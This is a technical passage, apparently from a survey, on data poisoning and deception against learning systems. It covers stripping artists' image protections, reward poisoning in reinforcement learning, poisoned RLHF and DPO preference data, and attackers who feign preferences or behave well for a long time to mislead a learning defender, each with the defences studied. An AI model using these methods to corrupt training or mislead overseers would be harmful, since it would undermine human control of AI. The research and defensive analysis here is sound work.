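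A trainer that doesn't want to wait can run the photo-altering tools itself. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on photographs of other people and trained a model to match the altered and unaltered versions. The model's error rate was no higher for protected users than for anyone else. They also built a detector that found altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall. A trainer that detects and discards a person's altered photographs may still be able to recognize their face, because it can use any unaltered photograph of them, and one such photograph greatly weakened the protection.

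In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the same approach against artists' tools. They ran the tools on ordinary pictures and trained a network on the results to reconstruct the pattern that the tools add. LightShed flags pictures that contain the pattern and subtracts it. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, flagged no clean ones and effectively removed the poison. At that detection rate, owners would have to post about 500,000 poisoned pictures of one concept for 100 to go undetected. The filters that Shan and colleagues had tested did far worse. For example, one based on unusually high training loss caught 47% of the poison while discarding 10% of the clean data.

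Removing the protection no longer requires a special tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with instructions such as "Denoise this image". The method removed protections in eight case studies covering six kinds of protection, and more capable models removed more. In a user study on Mist, a tool similar to Glaze, the method produced better pictures than LightShed. The researchers also tried to redesign the alterations in two of the protection schemes to survive the method, but failed.

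The toolmakers don't claim their protection is permanent. Nightshade's developers warned at its release that AI companies would probably find ways around it. In 2024, researchers removed Glaze's protection by adding noise to pictures and enlarging them with an AI model. The Glaze team acknowledged "significant results" against version 1.1 and released version 2.1 to resist the method. They described the contest as an "ongoing battle" and said artists would update the tool and reapply it to their pictures. Later that year, *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results from a removal method trained on version 2.1. Glaze's website now offers version 2.2.

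Altering photographs again protects them only from trainers who haven't yet copied the old versions. In a test by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, a user altered half their photographs with the original Fawkes and half with a stronger update. The update alone could fool the model completely, but with this mix the model's error rate for that user was only 6%.

A delay may still help an artist. A face changes slowly, so a company can wait years and still recognise it from old photographs, whereas someone who wants to copy an illustrator's newest style has to wait until a removal method works on the current protection tool. But Pleimling and colleagues' results suggest that this wait may now be short, at least for tools like Mist.

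### Who counts as the attacker

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues follow convention in calling the user who alters photographs the attacker and the trainer the defender, though they note that the trainer aims to breach the user's privacy. Pleimling and colleagues reverse the terms, calling the owner who protects a picture the defender and whoever removes the protection the attacker.

Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial". In their view, users who coordinate their data are legitimately pursuing interests that differ from the firm's. They add that few researchers have questioned the field's habit of taking the institution's side. Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's developers, said in a University of Chicago podcast that the tool gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

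The argument for keeping the word "attacker" is that poisoning can harm people who did nothing to the data owner. *Data Leverage* notes that poisoning involves deception and generally has to affect a platform's other users to hurt the company. A child who asks an image model for a dog and gets a cat hasn't taken anyone's work, and a freelancer who doesn't know about the secret symbol may lose jobs to those who do. This argument is stronger for Nightshade, which changes a model for everyone who uses it, than for Glaze or unlearnable photographs, which mainly affect people who train on the protected pictures.

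The term "attacker" describes the technique accurately, and the formulas are the same whoever uses it, but the term can make it easy to count only the trainer's losses. In the exclusion game, with a free and perfect removal tool, the trainer gains 2 from the work and the owner loses 4, so the two together are worse off than if the trainer had left the work alone. The tool looks like a successful defence if only the trainer's result is counted.

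## Steering a learning agent towards a chosen policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of situations, called states, and receives a numerical reward after each action. It uses this experience to learn a rule, called a policy, that assigns an action to each state so as to earn as much reward as possible over time.

Reward poisoning means changing the recorded rewards, as little as possible, so that the agent adopts a policy the attacker has chosen, called the target policy. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews so that an online shop's ranking system promotes a product. The seller doesn't necessarily want to harm the shop, and if customers like the product, the shop may lose nothing.

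### Real incentives and false records

The mathematics of these attacks originated in less adversarial settings. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, studied how an interested party can influence an agent by adding rewards, such as a teacher offering gold stars for correct homework or a firm offering discounts. If the interested party knows what the agent values and which policy it wants the agent to follow, the linear program in Zhang, Parkes and Chen's *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (2009) can find suitable incentives.

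These incentives are real and can only add to the agent's rewards, so they never leave it worse off by its own measure, and it loses nothing by ignoring them. A poisoner changes only the recorded rewards, so the agent expects those but receives the true ones. Whether this harms the agent depends on the target policy.

A well-meaning designer may also change the recorded rewards. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) considers a designer who wants to keep an agent away from unsafe actions while it still does well at its original task. The paper calls this a dual of reward poisoning. It is harder to compute because the designer would accept any safe policy, and there may be exponentially many, whereas an attacker has one policy to promote. Even finding a change close to the optimal one is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to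 exist.

### The smallest change that works

Let R be the true rewards, R̂ the recorded ones, π† the target policy and m a margin. Write ρ(π, R̂) for the average reward that policy π would earn under R̂, with later rewards counting for less. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\hat R}\; \lVert \hat R - R \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi^{\dagger}, \hat R) \ge \rho(\pi, \hat R) + m \;\text{ for every other policy } \pi.$$

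The margin ensures that an agent that makes small calculation errors still picks the target policy. In the standard setting, where every policy visits every state, the attacker has to check only the policies that differ from the target in a single state. With ten states and four actions, that is 30 policies out of more than a million.

Suppose an agent chooses between two options with true rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, and the attacker wants it to prefer the second by a margin of 0.1. The first option leads by 0.4, so the attacker has to shift the difference by 0.5. Splitting the change equally between the two rewards minimizes the squared distance and gives recorded rewards of 0.75 and 0.85. The squared distance is then 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, half of what it would be if the attacker changed only one reward.

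More generally, if the target policy leaves the agent worse off by g, the squared distance is (g + m)²/2. The attacker therefore has to make larger changes for harmful targets than for mild ones, and doesn't have to change anything if the target already leads by the margin m.

The same recorded rewards, 0.75 and 0.85, can result from very different true rewards. The table shows what the agent really earns in four cases.

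| True rewards | Always option 1 | Always option 2 (the target) | Each half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.77 and 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 and 0.85 (no attack) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.8 |

The target is bad for the agent in the first row and harmless in the second. In the third, it is already the agent's best choice, and the attack only makes its advantage look larger. The attacker has the same goal in all three rows, so how much the two sides conflict depends on the true rewards, which the agent can't see.

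### Working back to the true rewards

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a defence in which the agent considers every set of true rewards that the attacker's method could have turned into the recorded ones. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across those sets.

In the example, the agent can tell that option 2 is the target, because it has the highest recorded reward. Suppose it also knows that the margin is 0.1. The cheapest attack takes as much from option 1 as it adds to option 2, so the true rewards must be 0.75 + t and 0.85 − t, for some t that is zero or more. If the agent chooses option 1 with probability p, it really earns

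$$p\,(0.75 + t) + (1-p)(0.85 - t) = 0.85 - 0.1p + (2p-1)\,t.$$

If p is below ½, a large t could make the agent's earnings arbitrarily low. If p is ½ or more, the worst case is t = 0, and earnings in that case are highest at p = ½. The agent therefore chooses each option half the time and earns 0.8, whereas it would earn 0.6 if it trusted the data.

This inference is possible only because the agent knows what the attacker wants. If the attacker could have had any aim, the recorded rewards would be consistent with any true rewards. An attacker who wants one target and changes the rewards as little as possible alters only the target's reward and those that would otherwise fall within the margin of it. If there were a third option with a recorded reward of 0.3, the agent could be sure that this reward was genuine.

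The method also works with many states, where the agent can compute its policy efficiently. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the policy's true score is never lower than its score on the recorded rewards. They also limit how much the agent loses compared with the best policy. Let L be the loss from following the target, and d the amount by which the defence scores below the target on the recorded rewards. If actions don't affect which states come next, the agent's loss is at most the larger of d and

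$$\tfrac{1}{2}(L + m) + d - m.$$

In the example, L = 0.4, m = 0.1 and d = 0.05, so the limit is 0.2, which is exactly what the agent loses. If actions strongly affect later states, this second guarantee can fail. The agent may then do worse than if it had followed the target, although the guarantee about its true score still holds. In a test with four states, the target policy had a true score of −0.42, the defence scored 0.03 and the best policy scored 0.34.

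Choosing each option half the time limits the agent's loss whether or not the record was poisoned. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to the true rewards being 1.0 and 0.6, and the remaining probability to the record being genuine. Option 1 then earns 0.75 + 0.25q on average and option 2 earns 0.85 − 0.25q. Option 1 is better if q is above 20% and option 2 if it is below, so an agent with a reliable estimate of q would have no reason to mix them. Banihashem and colleagues suggest adding such prior knowledge in future work.

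### What happens if the agent guesses wrong

In practice, the agent is unlikely to know the margin, so Banihashem and colleagues let it assume an upper limit. If the limit is too low, the defence does nothing. For example, an agent that expects margins of at most 0.05 would conclude that a lead of 0.1 can't come from an attack, so it would choose option 2 and earn 0.6.

Setting the limit too high does no harm if there was an attack, because the agent can read the actual margin from the smallest lead in the record. If there was no attack, a limit that is too high can lower the agent's reward. Suppose the record shows genuine rewards of 0.6 and 0.9. An agent that allows for margins of up to 0.5 would suspect an attack with a margin of 0.3, choose each option half the time and earn an average of 0.75 instead of 0.9.

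An attacker who knows the limit can choose a margin just above it. In the original example, this raises the squared distance from 0.125 to about 0.4 if the limit is 0.5, but hardly at all if the limit is 0.1. A high limit may therefore deter attackers with small budgets, but the agent does worse when nobody attacks. Banihashem and colleagues do not solve this game between attacker and defender.

The defence also looks for leads that match the margin to within a small tolerance, 0.0001 in most tests. Random noise added after the attack can hide these matches. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 made the defence more robust to noise, but a wide tolerance can also make genuine rewards look suspicious when there is no noise.

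The agent may also be wrong about how the attacker measures the size of its changes. If the attacker minimises the total absolute change instead of the squared distance, it can leave option 1 at 1.0 and raise option 2 to 1.1 without making a larger total change. The agent would then choose each option half the time and expect at least 1.05, but would earn 0.8. This is still more than 0.6, but the guarantee no longer holds.

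Another attacker might leave option 2 at 0.6 and lower option 1 to 0.5. Worst-case reasoning would not help the agent, even if it knew this method. The true reward for option 1 could be anything from 0.5 upwards, so the agent would assume 0.5 and choose option 2, the attacker's target.

### Attacks on an agent as it learns

Lowering rewards only for the other options makes particular sense when the attacker changes rewards while the agent is still learning. The attacker then has to change a reward only when the agent strays from the target, which a good learner does less and less often. If the agent tries option 1 on 100 of 10,000 steps, the attacker makes 100 changes of 0.5 each, which averages 0.005 per step. The attacker therefore needs fewer changes against an agent that learns faster.

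The attacker may not need to know much in advance either. Rakhsha and colleagues designed an attack on a series of agents that learn the same task one after another, such as virtual assistants for different users. The attacker first gives some agents random rewards of 0 or 1, which leads them to try everything. By watching them, the attacker learns enough to steer later agents.

Some target policies take a lot of tampering to reach, even when the agent has no defence. Suppose a shop sells three products at low, medium and high prices, and its agent assumes that reward changes with price along a straight line. An attacker can tilt the line to make the cheapest or the most expensive product look best, but no straight line has its highest point in the middle. To promote the medium-priced product, the attacker would have to keep changing rewards for as long as the agent learned.

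*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an exact test for environments in which rewards and state transitions are linear in a set of features. The test finds the largest lead the attacker can give the target without changing the target's own rewards. If that lead is positive, the total poisoning needed grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. Otherwise, it must grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard agent with no defence.

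They tried the test on three simulated control tasks, with targets such as making a running robot go backwards. Attacks succeeded in 97–100% of the cases the test classed as vulnerable and failed in 88–93% of those it classed as robust. These tasks aren't linear, so the researchers first had to train a model to find suitable features. The same task could be classed as vulnerable in one training run and robust in another, so the result applies to the learned features and doesn't show that the task itself is safe.

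### Poisoned comparisons

Attackers can also steer a model that learns from people's comparisons, as in RLHF. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) examine how many comparisons an attacker must add to install a target policy. They study both RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the comparisons without learning a reward function first.

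DPO fits the comparisons with a logistic formula, so each planted comparison has a limited effect, as in the earlier bound for logistic regression. If the attacker supplies all the data and wants to reach the parameters θ† exactly, the number of comparisons n must satisfy

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda\, \lVert \theta^{\dagger} - \theta_{0} \rVert^{2}}{0.28}.$$

Here θ₀ is the model's parameters before this training, and λ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from them. An attacker therefore needs at least four times as many comparisons to reach a target twice as far away. Nika and colleagues conclude that the further the target is from the original model, the more DPO tends to stay close to that model under attack, compared with RLHF. As with the two options, a small change is the easiest for an attacker to make. Their analysis assumes that the attacker can write a pair of answers with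 any desired difference in features, which may be hard to do with real text.

Newer work on defences covers other kinds of tampering. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) deals with attackers who reverse people's stated preferences. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers guarantees against changes to any part of the recorded data. According to the paper, earlier guarantees this broad were mostly theoretical results for simplified settings.

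### Several agents

When several agents learn from the same recorded data, each agent's best action may depend on what the others do. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023), the attacker makes each agent's target action dominant, meaning it looks best whatever the others do. The attacker then only has to assume that agents avoid any action that is always worse than another.

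The victims may even benefit. Suppose two agents learn from a record of this prisoner's dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

To make cooperation look better than defection by 0.1, the attacker has to shift the difference in reward between them by 2.1 when the other agent cooperates and by 1.1 when it defects. If each outcome appears once in the record, the changes for both agents add up to 6.4. Both then cooperate and really earn 3 each instead of 1. Wu and colleagues point out that a benevolent party could use their method to coordinate agents for the common good.

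If rewards must lie between −b and b, the attack may be impossible. Careful agents allow for an error of up to u in each estimated reward, and the target has to stay ahead despite these errors. Wu and colleagues prove that an attack with margin m is possible in a game of H rounds if

$$m \le 2b - (H+1)\,u.$$

For example, with b = 5, u = 1 and m = 0.1, this guarantees that the attack can work in games of up to eight rounds. The record must also contain every combination of actions in every state. Otherwise, the attacker can't control some learning methods. The amount the attacker must change can also grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has two actions, the attacker may have to reverse 4 comparisons for two agents but 5,120 for ten.

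A later paper, *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024), reduces these requirements for two agents in a zero-sum game. The attacker only has to make each target action the best response to the other, which makes the pair the game's only Nash equilibrium. The record therefore needs to cover only the outcomes in which at least one agent plays its target action.

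In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an attacker can make both agents always play rock by changing two results in a record of five games, so that rock appears to beat paper by 0.01. The changes total 2.02, compared with 4 for a simpler attack. The two agents then always tie, so on average neither does worse against the other than if both played at random. But anyone else could beat either of them by playing paper. In a game based on penalty kicks, installing a Nash equilibrium required about half as much change to the data as making the target actions dominant.

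Attackers generally can't install an equilibrium in which agents randomise, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often. The probabilities in such an equilibrium depend on the exact rewards, so even slight uncertainty in the agents' estimates of those rewards would change the probabilities.

An attacker who can't edit the rewards may still be able to influence an agent through another agent's behaviour. In an example from *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), the attacker controls one agent, which plays a or b. The victim earns 1 for matching it, 0 for failing to match and r for doing nothing. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing. The attacker's best strategy is to play a and b equally often, so that trying to match earns 0.5 on average. The attack therefore works only if r is at least 0.5 + m, where m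 is the required margin. If the attacker could edit the rewards without limit, raising r to 1 + m would be enough. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in general it is NP-hard even to decide whether an attack through another agent's behaviour is possible.

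## Attackers who hide what they want

Several of the defences above require the defender to know the attacker's payoffs. The mail provider must know them to choose a screening rate that deters the spammer, and an agent with poisoned rewards can recover the true ones only if it knows how the attacker chose the changes. A defender who lacks this knowledge can try to learn it by watching the attacker, but the attacker can poison this data too by changing how it behaves.

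### One guard and two targets

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, study the problem in security games, where a defender divides a few guards among several targets and an attacker picks one target. Airports and coast guards use such models to plan patrols. The targets could also be two sources of training data, and the guard could be a reviewer who has time to check only one each day.

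In the main example, the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, while the attacker gains 3 from target A and 1 from target B. If the guard is at the attacked target, neither player gains or loses anything.

| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard at A** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Guard at B** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The defender chooses how often to guard each target. The attacker sees these probabilities, called the coverage, but not where the guard is on a given day. If the defender knows the payoffs, it does best to guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, or (3/4, 1/4). The attacker then expects 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 from A and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 from B. By the usual convention, an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers, here A, so the defender gets −1/4.

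A defender who doesn't know the payoffs can try different coverages and record which target the attacker picks. Each trial works like a training example, with the coverage as the input and the attacked target as the label. An honest attacker chooses A if the guard is there less than three quarters of the time, and B otherwise. The defender looks for the coverage at which the attacker switches and commits to it.

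Now suppose the attacker pretends that A is worth only 1. It then has to attack B whenever the guard is at A more than half the time, so it mislabels every trial where A's coverage is between 1/2 and 3/4. At (0.6, 0.4), for example, it attacks B for 0.6 when A would have given it 1.2. The defender concludes that the best coverage is (1/2, 1/2). Under the pretended values, both targets are equally attractive at that coverage, and the attacker picks A from then on.

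| Attacker's behaviour | Coverage learned | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (3/4, 1/4) | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Feigns equal interest | (1/2, 1/2) | −1/2 | 3/2 |

*Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (Nguyen and Xu, 2019) describes this kind of deception as a causative attack, meaning one that works through a learner's training data. Like other poisoners, the attacker solves a bilevel problem, but here the data is its own behaviour.

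### Why the attacker feigns pure hostility

With the feigned values, the game appears to be zero-sum. Gan and colleagues explain why by proving that, in any security game of this type, it is optimal for the attacker to make the defender play its maximin strategy.

The reason is that the defender can always guarantee itself its maximin payoff, ū, so it will never settle on a coverage that seems to give it less. Let r be the defender's payoff from stopping an attack on a certain target, p its payoff from failing to stop one, and c the probability that the guard is there. If the attacker is going to attack that target, the coverage the defender learns must satisfy

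$$c\,r + (1-c)\,p \;\ge\; \bar u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \;\ge\; \frac{\bar u - p}{r - p}.$$

No lie can reduce the protection of the attacked target below this limit, which is 1/2 in the example. The maximin strategy puts every target at its limit (or at zero, if the limit is negative). An attacker who makes the defender play maximin can therefore attack the target it really prefers, with that target at the lowest protection any lie could produce.

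Pretending that the game is zero-sum is enough if the defender's maximin strategy gives every target partial protection. An attack on any target then harms the defender equally and supposedly benefits the attacker equally, so the attacker can choose any target without contradicting the lie. Under the same condition, every optimal lie leads the defender to play the maximin strategy.

Nguyen and Xu prove a similar theorem and give an example in which the attacker must adjust the lie. One of three targets matters so little to the defender that the maximin strategy leaves it unguarded. An honest attacker would face coverage of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and attack this third target, and both sides would get 1/3. With the best lie, the coverage becomes (2/3, 1/3, 0), and the attacker gets 1 from the same target while the defender gets 0. A purely hostile attacker would ignore a target that matters so little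 to the defender, so the liar must claim slightly more interest in it than such an attacker would have.

A record that looks purely hostile is weak evidence that the attacker is purely hostile. An attacker with a specific goal has a reason to behave like a vandal, so its record may be identical to that of a real vandal, who has no reason to lie. In either case, the defender learns only to play its maximin strategy, which it could have found without any data.

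### Committing to a policy

The attacker can exploit the defender because the defender always plays whatever coverage looks best. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender instead commit to a policy, a rule that maps what it learns to what it will play. This adds a second Stackelberg game on top of the first, in which the defender leads by announcing the policy and the attacker responds by choosing what to let the defender learn.

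Suppose attackers value targets A and B either at 3 and 1 or at 1 and 1. The defender announces that it will guard A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4 if it learns that A is worth more. If the targets seem equal, it will guard A with probability 1/2 and B with probability 49/100, leaving the guard idle 1% of the time. An attacker who values the targets equally now prefers B, which gives it 0.51 instead of 0.50. An attacker who only pretends to value them equally must also attack B to keep up the pretense, and gets 0.51 instead of the 0.75 it would have received by being honest. If both kinds of attacker are equally common, the defender's average payoff is about −0.38, compared with −0.5 if it ignores the deception.

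The shift must apply only when the targets seem equal. Gan and colleagues suggest, as an example, reducing the protection of B by 0.01 whatever the defender learns. But when protection is 0.75 for A and 0.24 for B, an honest attacker who values A at 3 and B at 1 would also prefer B, and the defender would lose 0.76.

One correction is also not enough if the attacker can claim any values it likes. For example, if it pretends that A is worth 1.1, the defender plays about (0.52, 0.48) and the attacker gets 1.43 from A. The policy has to deal with every type of attacker the defender might face, where a type is a full set of payoffs. For a finite list of types, Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy, and no attacker gains by lying to a defender who follows it.

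"Best" here is measured by the defender's payoff divided by what it would get from an honest attacker of the same type, using the type for which this ratio is lowest. The researchers first shift all payoffs so that none is negative. No policy does better than maximin against a truly hostile attacker, so if they compared worst-case payoffs instead, a defender who ignored deception would score as well as any other.

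They suggest a heuristic for types that the defender can't list. When several targets are equally attractive to the claimed type, the defender uses tiny shifts in coverage to steer the attacker to one of them at random, favouring those where an attack does less harm. In the two-target example, an attacker who feigned equal interest would have to attack A and B equally often, for an average of 1. That is less than 1.5 but more than 0.75, so the attacker would still gain by lying.

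Gan and colleagues tested the policies on randomly generated games, many of them with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 attacker types. When all the types were random, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. When the researchers added a purely hostile type, it lost much more. The best policy sometimes did almost as well as if the attackers had been honest, and the heuristic usually fell between that policy and ignoring deception. An attacker therefore gains much more from deception if it has a convenient type to imitate. In data poisoning, a vandal is a plausible type to imitate.

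Nguyen and Xu found significant losses even when the attacker could only exaggerate or understate its payoffs within a narrow range. The losses grew when the range was wider and when the attacker could lie about more targets. Their attacker could choose any values within the range, which probably explains why it did better than an attacker that had to pick from a random list.

### Deception in other games

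The maximin theorem depends on the two sides in a security game always disagreeing about whether an attack on a given target should succeed. Nguyen and Xu show that the theorem can fail when the players have more in common. In one example, two people want to spend an evening together, but the leader prefers the opera and the follower prefers basketball. Each gets 2 if they go together to the event that player prefers, 1 if they go together to the other event, and nothing if they go separately. If the follower is honest, the leader picks the opera. If the follower pretends that they will go to the basketball regardless, the leader goes there too, and the follower gets 2. Pretending to be hostile would get the follower only 4/3.

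Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, showed that such deception lets the follower bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, and no others. The follower can do this by acting as if it would give the worst possible reply to every commitment except the one it wants. A leader might notice that no fixed set of payoffs could produce this behaviour, but Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can always efficiently compute a set of false payoffs that leads to the same outcome. The leader therefore can't rule out deception by checking that the follower's behaviour is consistent.

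Their example of how much a follower can gain resembles bargaining. The leader either demands or concedes, and the follower accepts or walks away. If the follower accepts, whoever gets their way receives 1 and the other gets 0. If the follower walks away, the leader gets 0 and the follower gets the value of its best alternative, say 0.1. The leader can then demand 90% of the time and the follower will still accept, so on average the leader gets 0.9 and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower pretends its alternative is worth 0.99, the leader demands only 1% of the time, and the payoffs become 0.01 and 0.99. A data owner could exaggerate its other offers to a developer in the same way.

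Deception can help both sides. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −2 if they both defect and −1 if they both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The leader expects an honest follower to defect, so it defects too. But if the follower pretends to like mutual cooperation slightly better than defecting against a cooperator, the leader can safely cooperate almost all the time, and both get close to −1. The lie has to be small, because the follower in the paper pretends to value mutual cooperation at 1, and a leader who can randomise would then cooperate only half the time, so the follower would gain nothing. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) includes another case in which the leader benefits, because the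 follower's manipulation partly corrects an error in the leader's estimation method.

In a different game constructed by Gan, Xu and colleagues, a leader who ignores deception gets a payoff arbitrarily close to zero, while one who accounts for it gets 0.5 by playing the same strategy whatever the follower seems to want. They also prove that in general games it is NP-hard even to find a policy close to the best one. The problem becomes tractable if the leader can randomise over outcomes and considers only policies under which the follower gains nothing by lying.

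The leader again did better in their random games than in these constructed cases. Trusting a deceitful follower usually hurt the leader only a little, because many lies did no harm and some helped. The harm grew with the number of possible types, and it was clearer when some types were more hostile than others.

### Dropping the act

These results assume that the attacker keeps acting as if its fake preferences were real after the defender has committed. Gan, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might stop pretending, but they leave out that possibility to keep the model simple.

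For the optimal lie in the two-target example, the assumption makes no difference. At (1/2, 1/2) the attacker prefers A, so it gains nothing by ending the pretence. But an attacker who plans to end it can tell a different lie. It can pretend to have almost no interest in A, so that the defender guards B nearly all the time. While it keeps up the pretence, it attacks B and gets almost nothing. Then it attacks A once and gains almost 3. The defender loses almost 1, twice the loss that the maximin strategy would have allowed, so it ends up worse off than if it had not tried to learn.

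In each round that the attacker keeps up this lie, it gives up the 1.5 it could have had by feigning equal interest, and the final attack brings only 1.5 more than usual. But if the final attack were worth ten times as much as the others, the extra 15 would make up for ten rounds of pretence. A poisoner might be in this position if it behaves well for months in order to corrupt one important training run.

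The policy remedy depends more heavily on the assumption. When the defender plays (1/2, 49/100), a pretender who stops pretending and attacks A gets 1.5 instead of 0.51. The defender can limit the damage by switching to (3/4, 1/4) as soon as this happens. Compared with an honest attacker, the pretender then gains 0.75 once but loses 0.24 for every round in which it attacked B, so it ends up worse off if it has to pretend for more than three rounds.

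However, the defender can't be sure that an attacker who picks A has lied. An attacker with equal interests is choosing between 0.51 and 0.50, and might easily pick A by mistake. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who make such mistakes, though not attackers who lie about their goals. The researchers simulated attacks on two computer networks with real software vulnerabilities, in 144 scenarios where the defender misjudged the attacker. Defenders who planned for mistakes did 46% to 175% better than those who used the standard method, mainly because the standard method assumes that an indifferent attacker will pick the target the defender prefers.

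That assumption matters in the two-target example too. If an honest attacker facing coverage of (3/4, 1/4) chose between the targets at random, the defender would get −1/2 on average, no better than with the maximin strategy. Coverage of (0.7, 0.3) is safer because it makes A more attractive to the attacker (0.9 against 0.7), and the defender loses only 0.3 when the attacker chooses A.

*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who can choose in which rounds to lie. The defender starts with a belief about the attacker's type and updates it after every attack. In games of two and three rounds, attackers lied most when the defender was quite unsure of their type, and more often when there were more targets. They lied less when the defender had enough guards to protect most of the targets. Defenders who assumed every attack was honest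 lost a lot, while those who allowed for lies avoided most of that loss.

The same team proves that a simple game with two targets, one guard and two possible attacker types has an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies, if the attacker sees the coverage before each attack. The defender in this game allows for deception and can adjust its coverage every round, whereas the defender in the earlier two-target example trusts what it has learned.

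### Learning from a patient attacker

An attacker may not need to feign any payoffs if the defender adjusts its behaviour automatically. If the defender learns to guard whichever target suffers more attacks, an attacker who attacks A 49% of the time and B 51% will always find the guard at B, and will average 1.47, almost as much as from the best lie. Many standard algorithms are "no-regret", meaning that in the long run they do about as well as the best single action. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) includes a proof that an opponent can get its Stackelberg leader outcome against any such algorithm by committing to a fixed strategy. The opponent can gain even more against some of these algorithms, but not against those that meet a stricter standard called no swap regret.

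Economists know a similar problem from pricing. If a seller raises the price for customers who have bought before, a patient customer will hold off buying to keep the price down. A seller who faces the same strategic customer repeatedly can do no better than charge the best one-off price every time. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, argue that pricing is an exception. They prove that in games with random payoffs, a leader can gain from learning with probability approaching one as the number of possible follower types grows, even if the follower is fully strategic.

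That result requires the leader to know how likely each type is and to commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. Without that commitment, followers hide information because they fear how the leader will use it, as when a factory produces less than it could to avoid a higher target next year. The leader must also care about its average payoff. Albert and colleagues point out that earlier work on a similar problem found no benefit from learning for leaders who wanted to maximize their worst-case payoff.

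A defender can also discourage lies by waiting before it acts on what it has seen. Suppose each round is worth γ times as much to the attacker as the one before, and the defender ignores each observation for D rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) gives a proof that the attacker will never sacrifice more than

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

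in any round in order to mislead the defender, because all the benefits of a lie come at least D rounds later.

In the two-target example, payoffs go up to 3, so the limit is three times as high. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, the attacker would give up at most about 0.15. It could still attack B when the guard was at A between 71% and 75% of the time, since it would lose little by doing so, but not when A was guarded less often. The defender would then guard A at least 71% of the time, and the attacker would get at most 0.87, compared with 1.5 from the lie without any delay. For a more patient attacker, with γ = 0.99, the same protection would require a delay of about 750 rounds, which is more than 14 years for a spam filter that retrains every week.

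## Defending against plausible goals instead of every possible harm

A defender who can't find out exactly what an attacker wants may still be able to rule out some goals. For example, a seller who doctors a product photo wants the item to look better than it is, never worse. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue in *Adversaries with Incentives* that protecting a model against every possible attack makes it less accurate, so defenders should use what they know about attackers' goals to concentrate on the attacks that somebody would want to carry out.

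In their experiments, the attackers alter images at test time rather than training data, so the results don't directly show how well the approach works against poisoning.

### A matrix of preferences

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into cats, dogs, cars and trucks, and an attacker wants it to mistake animals for vehicles or vehicles for animals. In the table, each row is a true label, each column is a prediction, and a 1 marks an outcome the attacker wants.

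| True label | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Dog** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Car** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Truck** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case attacker would have a 1 everywhere except on the diagonal.

The defender rarely knows the exact matrix, so it chooses a set U of matrices that it considers plausible. For example, U might contain every attacker who wants some or all of the changes of category in the table. Training then looks for the classifier f that solves

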